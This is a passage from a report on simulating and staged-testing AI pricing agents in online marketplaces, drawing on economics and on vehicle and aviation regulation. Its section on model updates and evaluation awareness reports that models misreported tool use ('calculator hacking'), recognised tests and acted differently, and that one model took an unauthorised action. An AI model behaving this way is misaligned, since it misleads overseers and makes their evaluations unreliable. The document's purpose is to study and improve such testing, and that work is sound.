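Updates are frequent and can make an agent better or worse. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which span only August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.1 introduced a new kind of misbehaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model used a browser tool to do arithmetic but presented this as a web search. In pre-release tests as a coding agent, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

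An agent can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes safety filters that can hand a conversation to a less capable model, which slightly worsened several measures of behaviour. A vendor that adjusts such a filter may therefore change which model negotiates with a customer, even though the main model stays the same.

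Agents can learn without any update, because what they store in memory or read in messages becomes part of their later prompts. A pricing agent that records which discounts worked will bargain differently after a thousand sales. Agents can also learn from each other, as those in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation did through their message board. Competing sellers have less reason to share what they know, though. Current safety tests reveal little about such learning. In Anthropic's automated audits, one investigator model plays all the other agents, which Anthropic lists as one of the audits' blind spots.

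OpenAI has tried to measure how much it matters that people adapt to a new model. Its method takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. This assumes that people will write to the new model as they wrote to the old one. To test this, OpenAI compared predictions based on earlier conversations with predictions based on conversations from after the release. A large part of the error, especially in the worst predictions, came from unrealistic software in the simulation, not from changes in what people wrote.

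That is reassuring for routine upgrades of a chatbot people already use, but much weaker evidence about the first shopping agent on a platform, since there are no earlier conversations to replay. Once the agent launches, customers may stop comparing prices themselves, and sellers may start writing product descriptions for agents. OpenAI also warns that old conversations can be a poor guide after a major product change, a new tool, a world event or a change of season.

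### When an agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Developers now measure it in different ways. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its work came from a test or from real use. The model labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations, and almost 100 per cent of records from traditional tests made up mostly of invented examples.

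Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in about 6 per cent of audit transcripts, significantly more than earlier models did. Counting these remarks can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found signs that it considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts. The two percentages come from different measures, so they don't show which model is more aware of being tested.

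It is less clear how much this awareness affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes conflicting results. Artificially raising or lowering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In one study, adding or removing remarks about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, such edits had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects.

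An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would after deployment. In some transcripts from an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it thought its surroundings were fake, and it took an unauthorised action anyway. These transcripts came mostly from a set that Anthropic had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how often this happens. An agent that treats a simulated market as a game might start a price war that it would avoid if real money were at stake.

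Some evaluators have judged certain results too unreliable to use. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says it withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder, because the model often recognised them as tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for the same reason.

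More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize. Sonnet 5 could tell fully invented conversations from real ones, but it did worse when Anthropic built the scenarios from real coding sessions or ran invented ones with real tools. A measure based on the model's internal activity could not distinguish between real sessions and scenarios built from them. A second measure, the model's own rating of each scenario's realism, could not identify invented scenarios that used real tools.

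OpenAI improved its simulated tools by giving the language model that generated their responses the original files, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to outside sources. A judge then tried to tell simulated records of agents' work from real ones. The share of comparisons in which it mistook the simulated record for the real one rose from 11.6 to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

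A simulation with invented shops and customers resembles the tests that models recognise most easily. After each run, a tester can ask the agent how likely it thinks it was in a test, and ask the same about records from real use. If the answers are far apart, the simulated market needs more realistic detail. Similar answers are weaker evidence of realism, because the agent may recognise a test without admitting it. The most extreme situations, such as a market collapse, will also remain hard to disguise, since there may be no real records to copy.

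### Lucas's argument about policy

Economists ran into the problem of people's adaptation long before there were AI agents. In the 1970s, large statistical models of the economy implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In 1976, Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such models could not support conclusions of this kind, however well they forecast the next few months. They described the economy with an equation of this form:

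y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, e(t) )

Here y(t) is the state of the economy at time t, x(t) includes the government's policy, e(t) is chance, and θ stands for numbers estimated from past data, such as how much more people spend when their income rises. To compare two policies, economists changed x and ran the model again with the same F and θ. But θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect to happen, so a new policy can change θ by changing those expectations.

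Consumer spending was one of Lucas's examples. Suppose people spend 90 per cent of any income they expect to last and save all temporary income. The extra spending that past data show for each extra euro of income is then:

0.9 × (variance of lasting income) / (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income)

If lasting differences account for two thirds of the variation in income, the estimate is 0.9 × 2/3, or 60 cents per euro. A model with this estimate predicts that any tax cut of 1 euro will raise spending by 60 cents. But a tax cut that people expect to last would raise it by 90 cents, and a one-off rebate would not raise it at all. The estimate was correct for the old mix of lasting and temporary income but is wrong for both policies.

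The same thing can happen in the kettle market. Suppose the website's logs show that rivals match only a third of price cuts, because most past cuts were short clearance sales. A new pricing agent that lowers prices permanently gives rivals a reason to match every cut. A simulation built from the logs would then underestimate the risk of a price war.

Lucas showed that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, but he didn't show how large the error would be. Keynesian economists questioned whether his argument explained why unemployment and inflation both rose in the 1970s. Lucas thought that people would usually adapt slowly, so some short-term forecasts may still hold. Forecasts about AI agents may fail much sooner, because a program that checks its rivals' prices every hour can change its strategy the same day.

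*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposed an early response, which was to let people's expectations change with the policy inside the simulation. Simulations with language-model agents can do something similar, because an agent that reads about a new fee can react to it without the tester specifying how. But Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, points to work showing that this strategy is open to Lucas's own criticism, and proposes modelling the policymakers' choices as well. In the kettle market, this would mean including the website's managers, who would probably change the rules soon after a price war began.

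### When a prediction changes its own outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank can retrain its model on the resulting data, but the new model leads to different interest rates, which change the data again. If retraining eventually produces the same model, the process has reached a stable point.

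Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the least curvature of the error measure that the designer tries to minimise, and β is a limit on how fast that measure's slope can change. If the measure is half the squared difference between prediction and outcome, both equal 1, as *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, so the condition becomes ε < 1. If the condition doesn't hold, retraining may still settle but isn't guaranteed to.

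Suppose the kettle website charges sellers for price changes above a daily limit. Each month it sets the limit to the average number of daily changes it measured in the previous month. A higher limit encourages more changes:

changes per day = 10 + s × limit

The number s is the sellers' sensitivity to the limit. If the first limit is 10, the following months look like this:

| Month | Limit if s = 0.5 | Limit if s = 1.2 |
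|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

A limit is stable only if it equals the behaviour it produces, so it must satisfy x = 10 + s × x, which gives x = 10 / (1 − s). If s is 0.5, the stable limit is 20, and the remaining distance to it halves every month. If s is 1.2, the formula gives −50, but a limit can't be negative. The limit instead moves further from −50 each month and never settles.

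A simulation of the first month alone would show 15 or 22 price changes per day, and neither number looks alarming. The tester can learn much more by running the simulation with limits of 10 and 20. If the higher limit increases the changes from 15 to 20, s is 0.5. If it increases them from 22 to 34, s is 1.2, and the website should not tie its limit to past behaviour. Even if the process settles, it may settle at an undesirable level. With s at 0.5, it settles at 20 changes a day, while a fixed limit of zero would keep sellers to 10.

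Some systems have no stable point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app would have this problem if every driver followed it, because drivers would crowd onto a road forecast to be clear and avoid one forecast to be jammed. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that retraining can quickly become unstable when responses jump like this. People usually differ enough to smooth out such jumps, but thousands of agents running on the same model might all switch at the same price.

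The theory also assumes that a model produces the same response whenever the designer deploys it, which is often false for AI agents. A vendor's update could raise s from 0.5 to 1.2 overnight, and a website that had been safe for a year would then have a runaway limit.

### Keeping a result up to date

One remedy is to let the simulated agents learn during the test, by keeping their memories from one simulated month to the next, trying new strategies and repeating the profitable ones. The tester then doesn't have to guess how sellers will respond to a higher limit. But the runs have to be much longer, and the agents may learn to exploit the simulation's flaws. If simulated customers never return faulty kettles, for example, the sellers may learn to sell faulty ones. The tester should also clear the memory of the agent under test before deployment, so that it doesn't apply those lessons to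 real customers. Learning during the test also can't show how the agents will behave after the vendor releases a new model.

The tester can prepare for unknown changes by testing a range of future behaviours instead of relying on a single forecast. In the price-change example, the tester could try values of s from 0 to 1.5 and report that the limit settles as long as s stays below 1. This conclusion still holds after any update that keeps s within that range.

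Past forecasting errors can suggest how wide a range to test. OpenAI's predictions of how often a new model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a company using a similar method predicts 10 cases of misbehaviour in 100,000 messages, it should also test its market with 7 cases and with 15. It should add a much more extreme case, because OpenAI's worst errors were roughly ten times larger. But the tester has to know what to vary, and before GPT-5.1 hardly anyone would have thought to include calculator hacking.

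An expiry date limits how long a company can rely on an old result. Suppose each of four vendors updates its pricing agent every 12 weeks, on dates unrelated to the others'. Two weeks after the test, the chance that no vendor has updated its agent is (10/12)⁴, or 48 per cent. After four weeks it is (8/12)⁴, or 20 per cent. A result valid for a year would still be in force many months after all four agents had changed. Yet most updates may make no difference to the market, so retesting every two weeks could waste a lot of money. A harmful update can also still arrive the day after a test.

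It makes sense, then, to repeat the test after defined changes as well. Anthropic has a rule of this kind for its own models. Its safety policy requires a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, according to Anthropic's report on Sonnet 5. Capability alone would be a poor trigger for an ecosystem, because a cheap and fairly weak agent could take over half the market. A platform could instead require a new test when:

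- the agent under test gets a new model, prompt or tool
- a vendor with more than a few per cent of the market updates its agent
- a vendor's market share reaches a level at which the simulated market failed
- the platform changes its fees or rules
- monitoring shows behaviour outside the range the tester tried

The tester could begin by repeating 30 earlier runs with the new agent, and run the full test only if the results differ. This saves money but detects only large changes. The triggers also depend on someone noticing the change, and vendors may not announce small updates. Twenty small updates could together change the market substantially without any of them triggering a test, so the expiry date is still necessary.

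### The case for open-ended simulations

All these remedies keep the rules of the simulated world fixed, even when the agents in it learn. Chen and colleagues object to fixed surroundings and want agents to be able to create new tasks, ways of communicating and social rules. They expect such open-ended simulations to become the main way to test adaptive AI within a decade.

Their best argument is that a fixed world excludes failures that depend on something invented after the tester built it. Suppose the kettle sellers' agents start sharing a list of customers who haggle, and then refuse to sell to anyone on it. A simulation whose only actions are listing, pricing and selling could not show this, however long it ran. Real agents with email and a browser might well do it.

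But the more freedom the agents have, the harder it is to validate the simulation. Testers have no real data to compare with an institution that exists only in the simulation. They can't set a precise failure criterion for an event they haven't imagined, and if each run develops differently, thirty runs may produce thirty different events, each seen only once. The new institution may also be an artefact, for instance if one agent falsely remembers an agreement and the others go along with it. Chen and colleagues suggest studying such errors instead of suppressing them, which is reasonable for research, but testers have to know whether the same thing could happen on the real platform. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to develop robust methods for evaluating emergent behaviour.

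The objection is strongest against using an open-ended simulation to predict what will happen, and much weaker against using it to collect ideas. If the list of hagglers appears in 2 of 50 open-ended runs, the tester can add it to an ordinary simulation as one more possible action. They can then define the failure, for example as more than 5 per cent of customers being unable to buy a kettle, and compare runs with and without the list. The open-ended runs only have to suggest the idea, because the ordinary simulation can go through the usual checks.

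## How driving and aviation regulators accept simulation as evidence

Regulators of cars and aircraft already accept simulation, alongside physical tests, as evidence that a product is safe. The applicant has to show where the simulation is accurate and where it isn't. The owner of an agent marketplace could require similar evidence before admitting a new agent, although a marketplace lacks some of the features that make simulation trustworthy in driving and aviation.

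### Why test drives are not enough

The most serious failures on the road are too rare to measure before release. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that their rate is no higher. The formula is the exact version of the 3/n rule for clean simulation runs, with miles in place of runs:

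n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the confidence level, here 0.95, and R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, which is 1 − 0.0000000109. The numerator is −2.996 and the denominator is about −0.0000000109, so n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

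Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take far longer. The cars would have to cause about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. The developer would replace the software many times in those years, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so road data can show sooner whether driverless cars cause fewer of them than human drivers do. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes. That implies roughly 1,030 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. But Waymo collected this data by running cars without drivers on public roads, so it couldn't have used it to decide whether to start running them.

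### How simulation counts towards a car's approval

The United Nations forum for vehicle standards developed a method that combines several checks on automated driving. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French government paper, lists them as audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. A simulator can try thousands of variations of a child running into the road. Engineers can check a few of them on a track with the real car and a dummy. Tests on real roads add situations that nobody thought to simulate.

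The forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The first, Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country can adopt through its own laws. The United States voted for it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but the law firm Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy it into national law (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

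Under these rules, the manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The Global Technical Regulation sets no numerical pass mark for the car. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft did not set one for the simulator either, but the manufacturer has to explain any differences between simulated and real results. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a requirement that virtual, track and road tests together cover enough situations to support the safety case. Both sources come from companies that sell simulation software and so have an interest in making the rules sound demanding.

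The EU has had its own rules since 2022. They originally applied only to small series, meaning at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit for cars that park themselves but kept it for other uses.

The original rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), set out in detail how a simulator earns credit. The manufacturer has to write a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority. For a shuttle bus that must stop for pedestrians, the main steps would be:

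1. **Scope.** State what the simulator is for and where it stops being valid. If its makers never compared it with driving on snow, its results on snow don't count.
2. **Management.** Store every version used for approval, and link each result to the version that produced it. If the simulator uses random numbers, measure how much its results vary, and make sure that any run can be repeated exactly.
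3. **Data and people.** Record where the data came from, and show that the staff know the simulator's limits.
4. **Verification.** Look for programming and rounding errors, and use sensitivity analysis to find the settings that matter most, such as the grip of the road.
5. **Validation.** Compare simulated and real results on chosen measures, such as when the bus starts to brake, against thresholds set for the purpose.
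6. **Uncertainty.** Work out how errors in the data, the settings and the structure of the model could change the result, then add a safety margin.

Suppose the simulated bus stops 2 metres before the pedestrian, and the combined uncertainty is 0.8 metres. The real bus should then stop at least 1.2 metres from the pedestrian. If the uncertainty were 2.5 metres, the same run would not show that the real bus stops in time.

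The authority reviews the handbook and may run its own physical tests. Draft UN guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also lets assessors vary the manufacturer's scenarios, which makes it harder to tune a car to the scenarios in its safety case.

Once the vehicle is on the road, EU rules require the manufacturer to report serious crashes without delay. The manufacturer must also show every year that the vehicle's performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before launch. The authority therefore learns whether the evidence it accepted was right, and can use that knowledge when it assesses the next application.

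### Simulated drives beside real ones

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, published a comparison of this kind in March 2025. It recreated real drives in its simulator, let the same software drive the simulated truck, and compared the paths of the real and simulated trucks. Waabi put the simulator's realism at 99.7 per cent. For a truck travelling at 30 metres per second, a difference of 0.3 per cent is about 9 centimetres after one second.

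An error of 9 centimetres is small enough for most driving on an open motorway, but it matters more beside a cyclist. The overall score can also be high even if a few drives have large errors. And because the score describes the truck's own path, it is weak evidence about how other drivers would react if the truck did something new.

In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues compared the outcomes of simulated and track tests rather than the paths. They simulated a self-driving car meeting a pedestrian who might hesitate while crossing, then repeated selected cases on a test track with a dummy. More than nine in ten of the tests that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only about six in ten of those that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe on the track. Both shares are rough because there were few track tests. In a search for failures, false alarms take up some track time,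 but the few missed dangers are the more serious error.

### Flight simulators and their limits

An experienced airline pilot can learn to fly a new type of airliner entirely in a simulator. The pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may have passengers on board, with a senior pilot supervising. Regulators allow this only with the most realistic simulators, which in the United States must meet the Level D standard.

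To qualify a flight simulator, its operator compares it with recordings from flight tests of the real aircraft. For a normal landing, US rules allow differences of up to 3 knots in airspeed, 1.5 degrees in pitch, and 10 feet or 10 per cent in height. Pilots also fly the simulator, because it can pass the numerical tests and still feel wrong. The operator repeats the numerical tests every year, which should reveal a worn part or a faulty software update.

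A flight simulator's approval is only as reliable as the flight data behind it. In 2009, an airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, after the captain responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up. Simulators at the time could teach pilots to react to the first signs of a stall but were often unrealistic beyond that point, because manufacturers had little flight data on full stalls. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended its simulator standards to full stalls in 2016, it let pilots with relevant experience judge the simulator where this data was missing.

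A marketplace's logs have the same gap for price wars. Expert judgement can help, as it did with stalls, but the FAA could find pilots who had stalled a similar aircraft, and a marketplace may not find anyone with comparable experience.

### How ACAS X won acceptance

Simulation played a larger part in the approval of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that succeeded TCAS. Near-collisions are too rare to measure its safety from real flights, and staging them with passengers on board would be unacceptable, so developers ran both systems through simulated encounters based on radar data.

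The most important measure is the ratio of the risk with one system to the risk with the other. Lee and colleagues cite near-collision probabilities of 1 in 5,700 for an ACAS X prototype and 1 in 4,600 for TCAS, which give a ratio of 4,600 / 5,700, or 0.81. ACAS X would therefore prevent about a fifth of the near-collisions that remain with TCAS.

This ratio is easier to defend than either probability alone. If the simulated encounters are twice as dangerous as real ones for both systems, the ratio is still right even though both probabilities are wrong. It becomes misleading if the error favours one system, for example if real pilots obey one system's instructions more often. A marketplace could compare its current agents with a proposed update in the same way.

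The acceptance also rested on flight tests, which the FAA began in 2013, and on the developers' studies of how often the system gave unnecessary alerts, since pilots may start to ignore a system that warns them constantly. Adaptive stress testing found rare failures for engineers to examine. RTCA's 2018 standard specifies the system's logic and the tests that each manufacturer's version must pass. The FAA then issued a technical standard under which manufacturers can have their equipment approved.

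Because the standard fixes the system's logic, one large simulation study is relevant to every aircraft that carries the system. An AI vendor can change its agent at any time, so earlier simulation results may no longer apply.

### NASA's scale for credibility

During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had hit the wing. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests behind the model. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died. NASA later developed a standard for models and simulations, first published in 2008, which rates several aspects of credibility from 0 to 4. The ratings for validation are roughly as follows:

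| Rating | Evidence that the simulation matches reality |
|---|---|
| 0 | Too little to judge |
| 1 | The model's basic assumptions agree with simple known cases |
| 2 | Its results agree with experiments on simplified parts of the problem |
| 3 | Its results agree with experiments on the problem of interest |
| 4 | Its results agree with data from the real system in operation |

A marketplace can use this scale if it rates each claim separately. A simulation might deserve a 4 for everyday price changes, which the marketplace can check against the platform's logs, and a 1 for price wars. Averaging the two would repeat the mistake with the foam by using good evidence about small events to support a conclusion about a large one. NASA separately rates factors such as input data quality and the treatment of uncertainty. SVS FEM's *Simulation Credibility* (2026), a presentation for engineers,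 shows a similar scale for factors like those in the EU rules.

### What a marketplace has and lacks

| Support for the simulation | Cars and aircraft | Agent marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Stable physics | Yes | Only fixed rules for money, stock and messages |
| Defined operating domain | Yes, though the applicant can't control the weather or other traffic | Partly, and the platform can enforce it |
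| Incident data | Long records and a human baseline | Detailed logs but few crises |
| Responsible applicant | A manufacturer or operator | Many vendors, with the platform as the best candidate |

A car's braking distance depends on its speed, its tyres and the road, all of which engineers can measure. A marketplace has some equally firm rules, such as the conservation of money in the simulated Nepalese town. But whether a seller matches a price cut does not depend on anything as stable.

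The operating domain is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. A marketplace has an advantage because it controls the software, so it can reject any sale above 500 euros, limit each seller to one price change an hour, and exclude agents it hasn't tested. It can't limit language in the same way, because a buyer's message may contain almost anything.

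Driving regulators have incident data to use as a baseline. Under the EU rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a human driver in comparable conditions. A platform can compare a market with and without the new agent, but it has no long record of how often markets of AI agents fail. It also needs to define what counts as an incident, because otherwise a year with no reports may only mean that incidents went unrecorded.

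The EU's rules on automated parking make the manufacturer solely responsible for compliance, even when other companies help operate the system. In the kettle market, the platform could take on that role for all the agents because it decides who may trade and sees every sale, but no vendor could. The platform would need contracts requiring vendors to announce updates.

### People in the road react too

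Pedestrians and other drivers are the closest parallel to stand-ins, because physics alone doesn't determine what they do. The EU rules distinguish open-loop tests, in which the surroundings ignore the car's actions, from closed-loop tests, in which they respond. Suppose an open-loop test replays a recording of a pedestrian who stepped out after a human driver slowed down. If the automated car doesn't slow down, the recorded pedestrian still steps out, whereas a real one would probably wait. Similarly, a replayed market doesn't respond to the trades of the agent being tested.

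Developers have far more data on road users than anyone has on trading agents. In a public contest that Waymo launched in 2023, researchers' models generate 32 different eight-second continuations of each recorded traffic scene. The score depends on how well these continuations match what the road users did. But a high score is mainly evidence of how road users react to the driving in the recordings, and they may react differently to a car with a new driving style.

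Physics also limits the error in simulating a pedestrian. A person may hesitate, turn back or run, but can't reach 60 kilometres per hour, so a tester can cover most of what a pedestrian might do in the next three seconds by varying speed and direction. Testers have no comparable way to cover what an agent might do. A trading agent, for example, can send thousands of messages in a minute, and its owner can start many copies.

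People also adapt to automated cars over time. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians would cross more boldly once they knew the cars would always stop. The rules deal with this mainly through monitoring after release, because a handbook written before launch can describe only how pedestrians behave at that time.

Driving regulators have less experience with failures that involve many automated cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and the outage caused a surge of these requests. This precaution works well for one car, but during the outage it led to blocked junctions across the city. A safety case for a single car could easily miss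 this problem, so a marketplace for AI agents that copied the driving rules would still have to add tests of the whole population of agents.

### A credibility file for the kettle website

A platform could adapt the simulation handbook to its own market. The file below, with invented numbers, would help the platform decide whether to admit a new pricing agent.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its first eight weeks, the agent will not lower the average kettle price by more than 15 per cent |
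| Scope | At most 10 per cent of sellers use the agent, with one price change per hour; holiday sales and deliberate attacks are outside the scope |
| Responsibility | The platform answers for the whole test, and the vendor for the version it supplied |
| Versions | Every model, prompt, tool and seed, with stored answers so that others can replay the runs |
| Input data | Sales and response times from the platform's logs; shops' costs from a survey; rivals' instructions are guesses |
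| Comparison with reality | Predictions for three earlier agent updates missed the real change in price by up to 3 percentage points |
| Simulated result | A fall of less than 9 per cent in 95 per cent of runs |
| Sensitivity | The least favourable instructions for rivals add 2 points |
| Result with margin | 9 + 2 + 3 = 14 per cent, just inside the limit |
| Outside check | An assessor chose 20 new variations and ran them independently |
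| Monitoring | Daily comparison with the forecast, and an immediate report if prices fall by 10 per cent |
| Expiry | After 12 weeks, or earlier if a major vendor updates its agent |

Adding the two allowances to the simulated result is crude, but cautious and easy to check. The 3-point error is the weak point because it comes from updates that caused no price war. The simulation may be much less accurate when many sellers start undercutting each other.

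The platform can instead narrow the conditions under which the simulation has to be right. For example, it could automatically block further price cuts once the average price falls by 10 per cent. The file would then need good evidence about the market up to that point, where the logs are more useful. It would also need separate tests of whether the block works and how the agents respond to it.

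## Simulation or staged rollout

After simulating and approving a new pricing agent, a platform can release it through a staged rollout, giving it to a small share of sellers first and widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. This tests the agent in a real market, without simulated participants. It doesn't replace simulation, however, because some failures begin only when many participants use the agent, and a small release can't reveal those.

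### Four kinds of gradual exposure

In silent running, the new agent receives the same live data as the current one, but the software only records its decisions. Live data contains problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a kettle listed in the wrong currency. However, nobody reacts to decisions that never take effect, so silent running has the same weakness as replaying old trades. The agent's tools must be unable to change anything, because agents have escaped from test environments before.

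In internal use, employees give the agent real work. Over several weeks, the agent builds up memories and half-finished tasks that a short simulation lacks. But employees know the product and have little reason to cheat their own company, so some of them have to play the attackers.

Releasing the agent to 1 per cent of users exposes it to customers who spend their own money and rivals who want to win. These people may do things the tester did not anticipate.

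The company then widens the release in steps. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) gives the example of LinkedIn raising the share over five days from 1 per cent to 2, 5, 10 and 20. Each step needs a rollback rule set in advance, such as returning to the previous share if the average price falls by 3 per cent within two days. For trading algorithms, the European Commission wants firms to start with cautious limits and monitor the algorithm more closely.

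### A failure that starts at 15 per cent

Suppose the kettle website has grown to 20,000 sellers, and 20 others see each seller's price cuts. The new agent answers one in three of the cuts it sees with a cut of its own, while older programs ignore them. If a is the share of sellers that use the new agent, each cut triggers this many further cuts on average:

R = 20 × 1/3 × a

If R is below 1, a chain of cuts ends after an average of 1 / (1 − R) cuts, including the first.

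| Share using the agent | Further cuts triggered by each cut (R) | Average length of a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 14% | 0.93 | 15 |
| 15% | 1.00 | No limit |

The releases at 1 and 5 per cent show no problem, and staying at 5 per cent for another year would not reveal one. At 10 per cent, chains of three price cuts hardly look like a price war. If the next step is 20 per cent, the platform moves directly from a healthy market to one in which price cuts can keep spreading.

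In this case, only a tester who records R would see a warning. R rises in proportion to the share, so a tester who measures 0.33 at 5 per cent can expect it to reach about 1 at 15 per cent. There would be no such warning in Granovetter's crowd. A threshold can also be as low as 2.2 per cent, the share of harmful agents at the threshold in WolfSociety's largest market, and a rollout could pass that within its first three steps.

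Real markets have adoption thresholds too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, which gained wide access to pricing software in 2017. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted it. The researchers had no records of when each station adopted the software, so they inferred the dates from sudden changes in pricing behaviour.

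A small random release would almost never create these conditions. If 5 per cent of stations get the software, the chance that both stations in a two-station town have it is 0.05², or 1 in 400. The chance that all three have it in a three-station town is 1 in 8,000. The average across all stations would barely change during the small release, even though a full release would make drivers pay more in nearly every such town.

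### When the two groups affect each other

Companies usually judge a small release with an A/B test, which compares users who have the new product with users who don't. This works if the groups don't affect each other, but sellers in the two groups affect each other when they compete.

Suppose every seller sells 10 kettles a week. A random 10 per cent then get the new agent, undercut the others and sell 19 each, while the others drop to 9. The test shows a gain of 10 kettles a week per seller with the agent, but total sales haven't changed. If lower prices don't attract extra buyers, a full release would put everyone back at 10 kettles a week, sold at a lower price. Statisticians call this problem interference.

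Releasing the agent by region avoids much of this problem. The platform gives the agent to all sellers in some regions and to none in the others, then compares the regions. On a website that delivers nationwide, dividing sellers by product category may work better, since few shoppers see products from different categories, such as a kettle and a lawnmower, as alternatives.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this bias on Airbnb. They grouped homes that people tended to view in the same search, then assigned higher or lower guest fees to individual homes in a quarter of the groups and to whole groups in the rest. Assigning fees home by home, the usual method, gave an estimated loss from higher fees of 0.207 bookings per home, on a scale that hides Airbnb's real figures. They estimated that 32.6 per cent of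 this was due to interference, which would leave a loss of about 0.14. Guests can still choose between homes in different groups, so the true bias may be larger.

Grouping makes results less precise, because sellers in one region tend to have good and bad weeks together. If m is the number of sellers per region and ρ the correlation between their results, the platform has to divide its sample size by:

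1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 40 regions of 500 sellers and a correlation of 0.05 within regions, the design effect is about 26, so 20,000 sellers provide as much information as about 770 independent ones. Holtz and colleagues had this problem in a second experiment, on Airbnb's price suggestions. Their best estimate was that interference caused 54 per cent of the apparent effect, but they had too little data to be sure that it caused any.

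The steps of a rollout can also help reveal interference. If the groups don't affect each other, the agent's measured benefit should stay roughly the same as its share grows, apart from changes over time. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) provides a formal test that uses data from several steps and doesn't require knowing how users affect each other. Interference can make the worse product look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines this problem for algorithms that learn from shared data and uses changes in overall performance during a rollout to judge whether the direction of an A/B result can be trusted.

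Cortez and colleagues go further and use the early steps to predict the effect of a full release. Let F(a) be the average outcome when a share a has the agent. If effects come from single agents or from pairs acting together, F is a quadratic curve, and three measurements determine it:

F(100%) = 36 F(0%) − 80 F(10%) + 45 F(20%)

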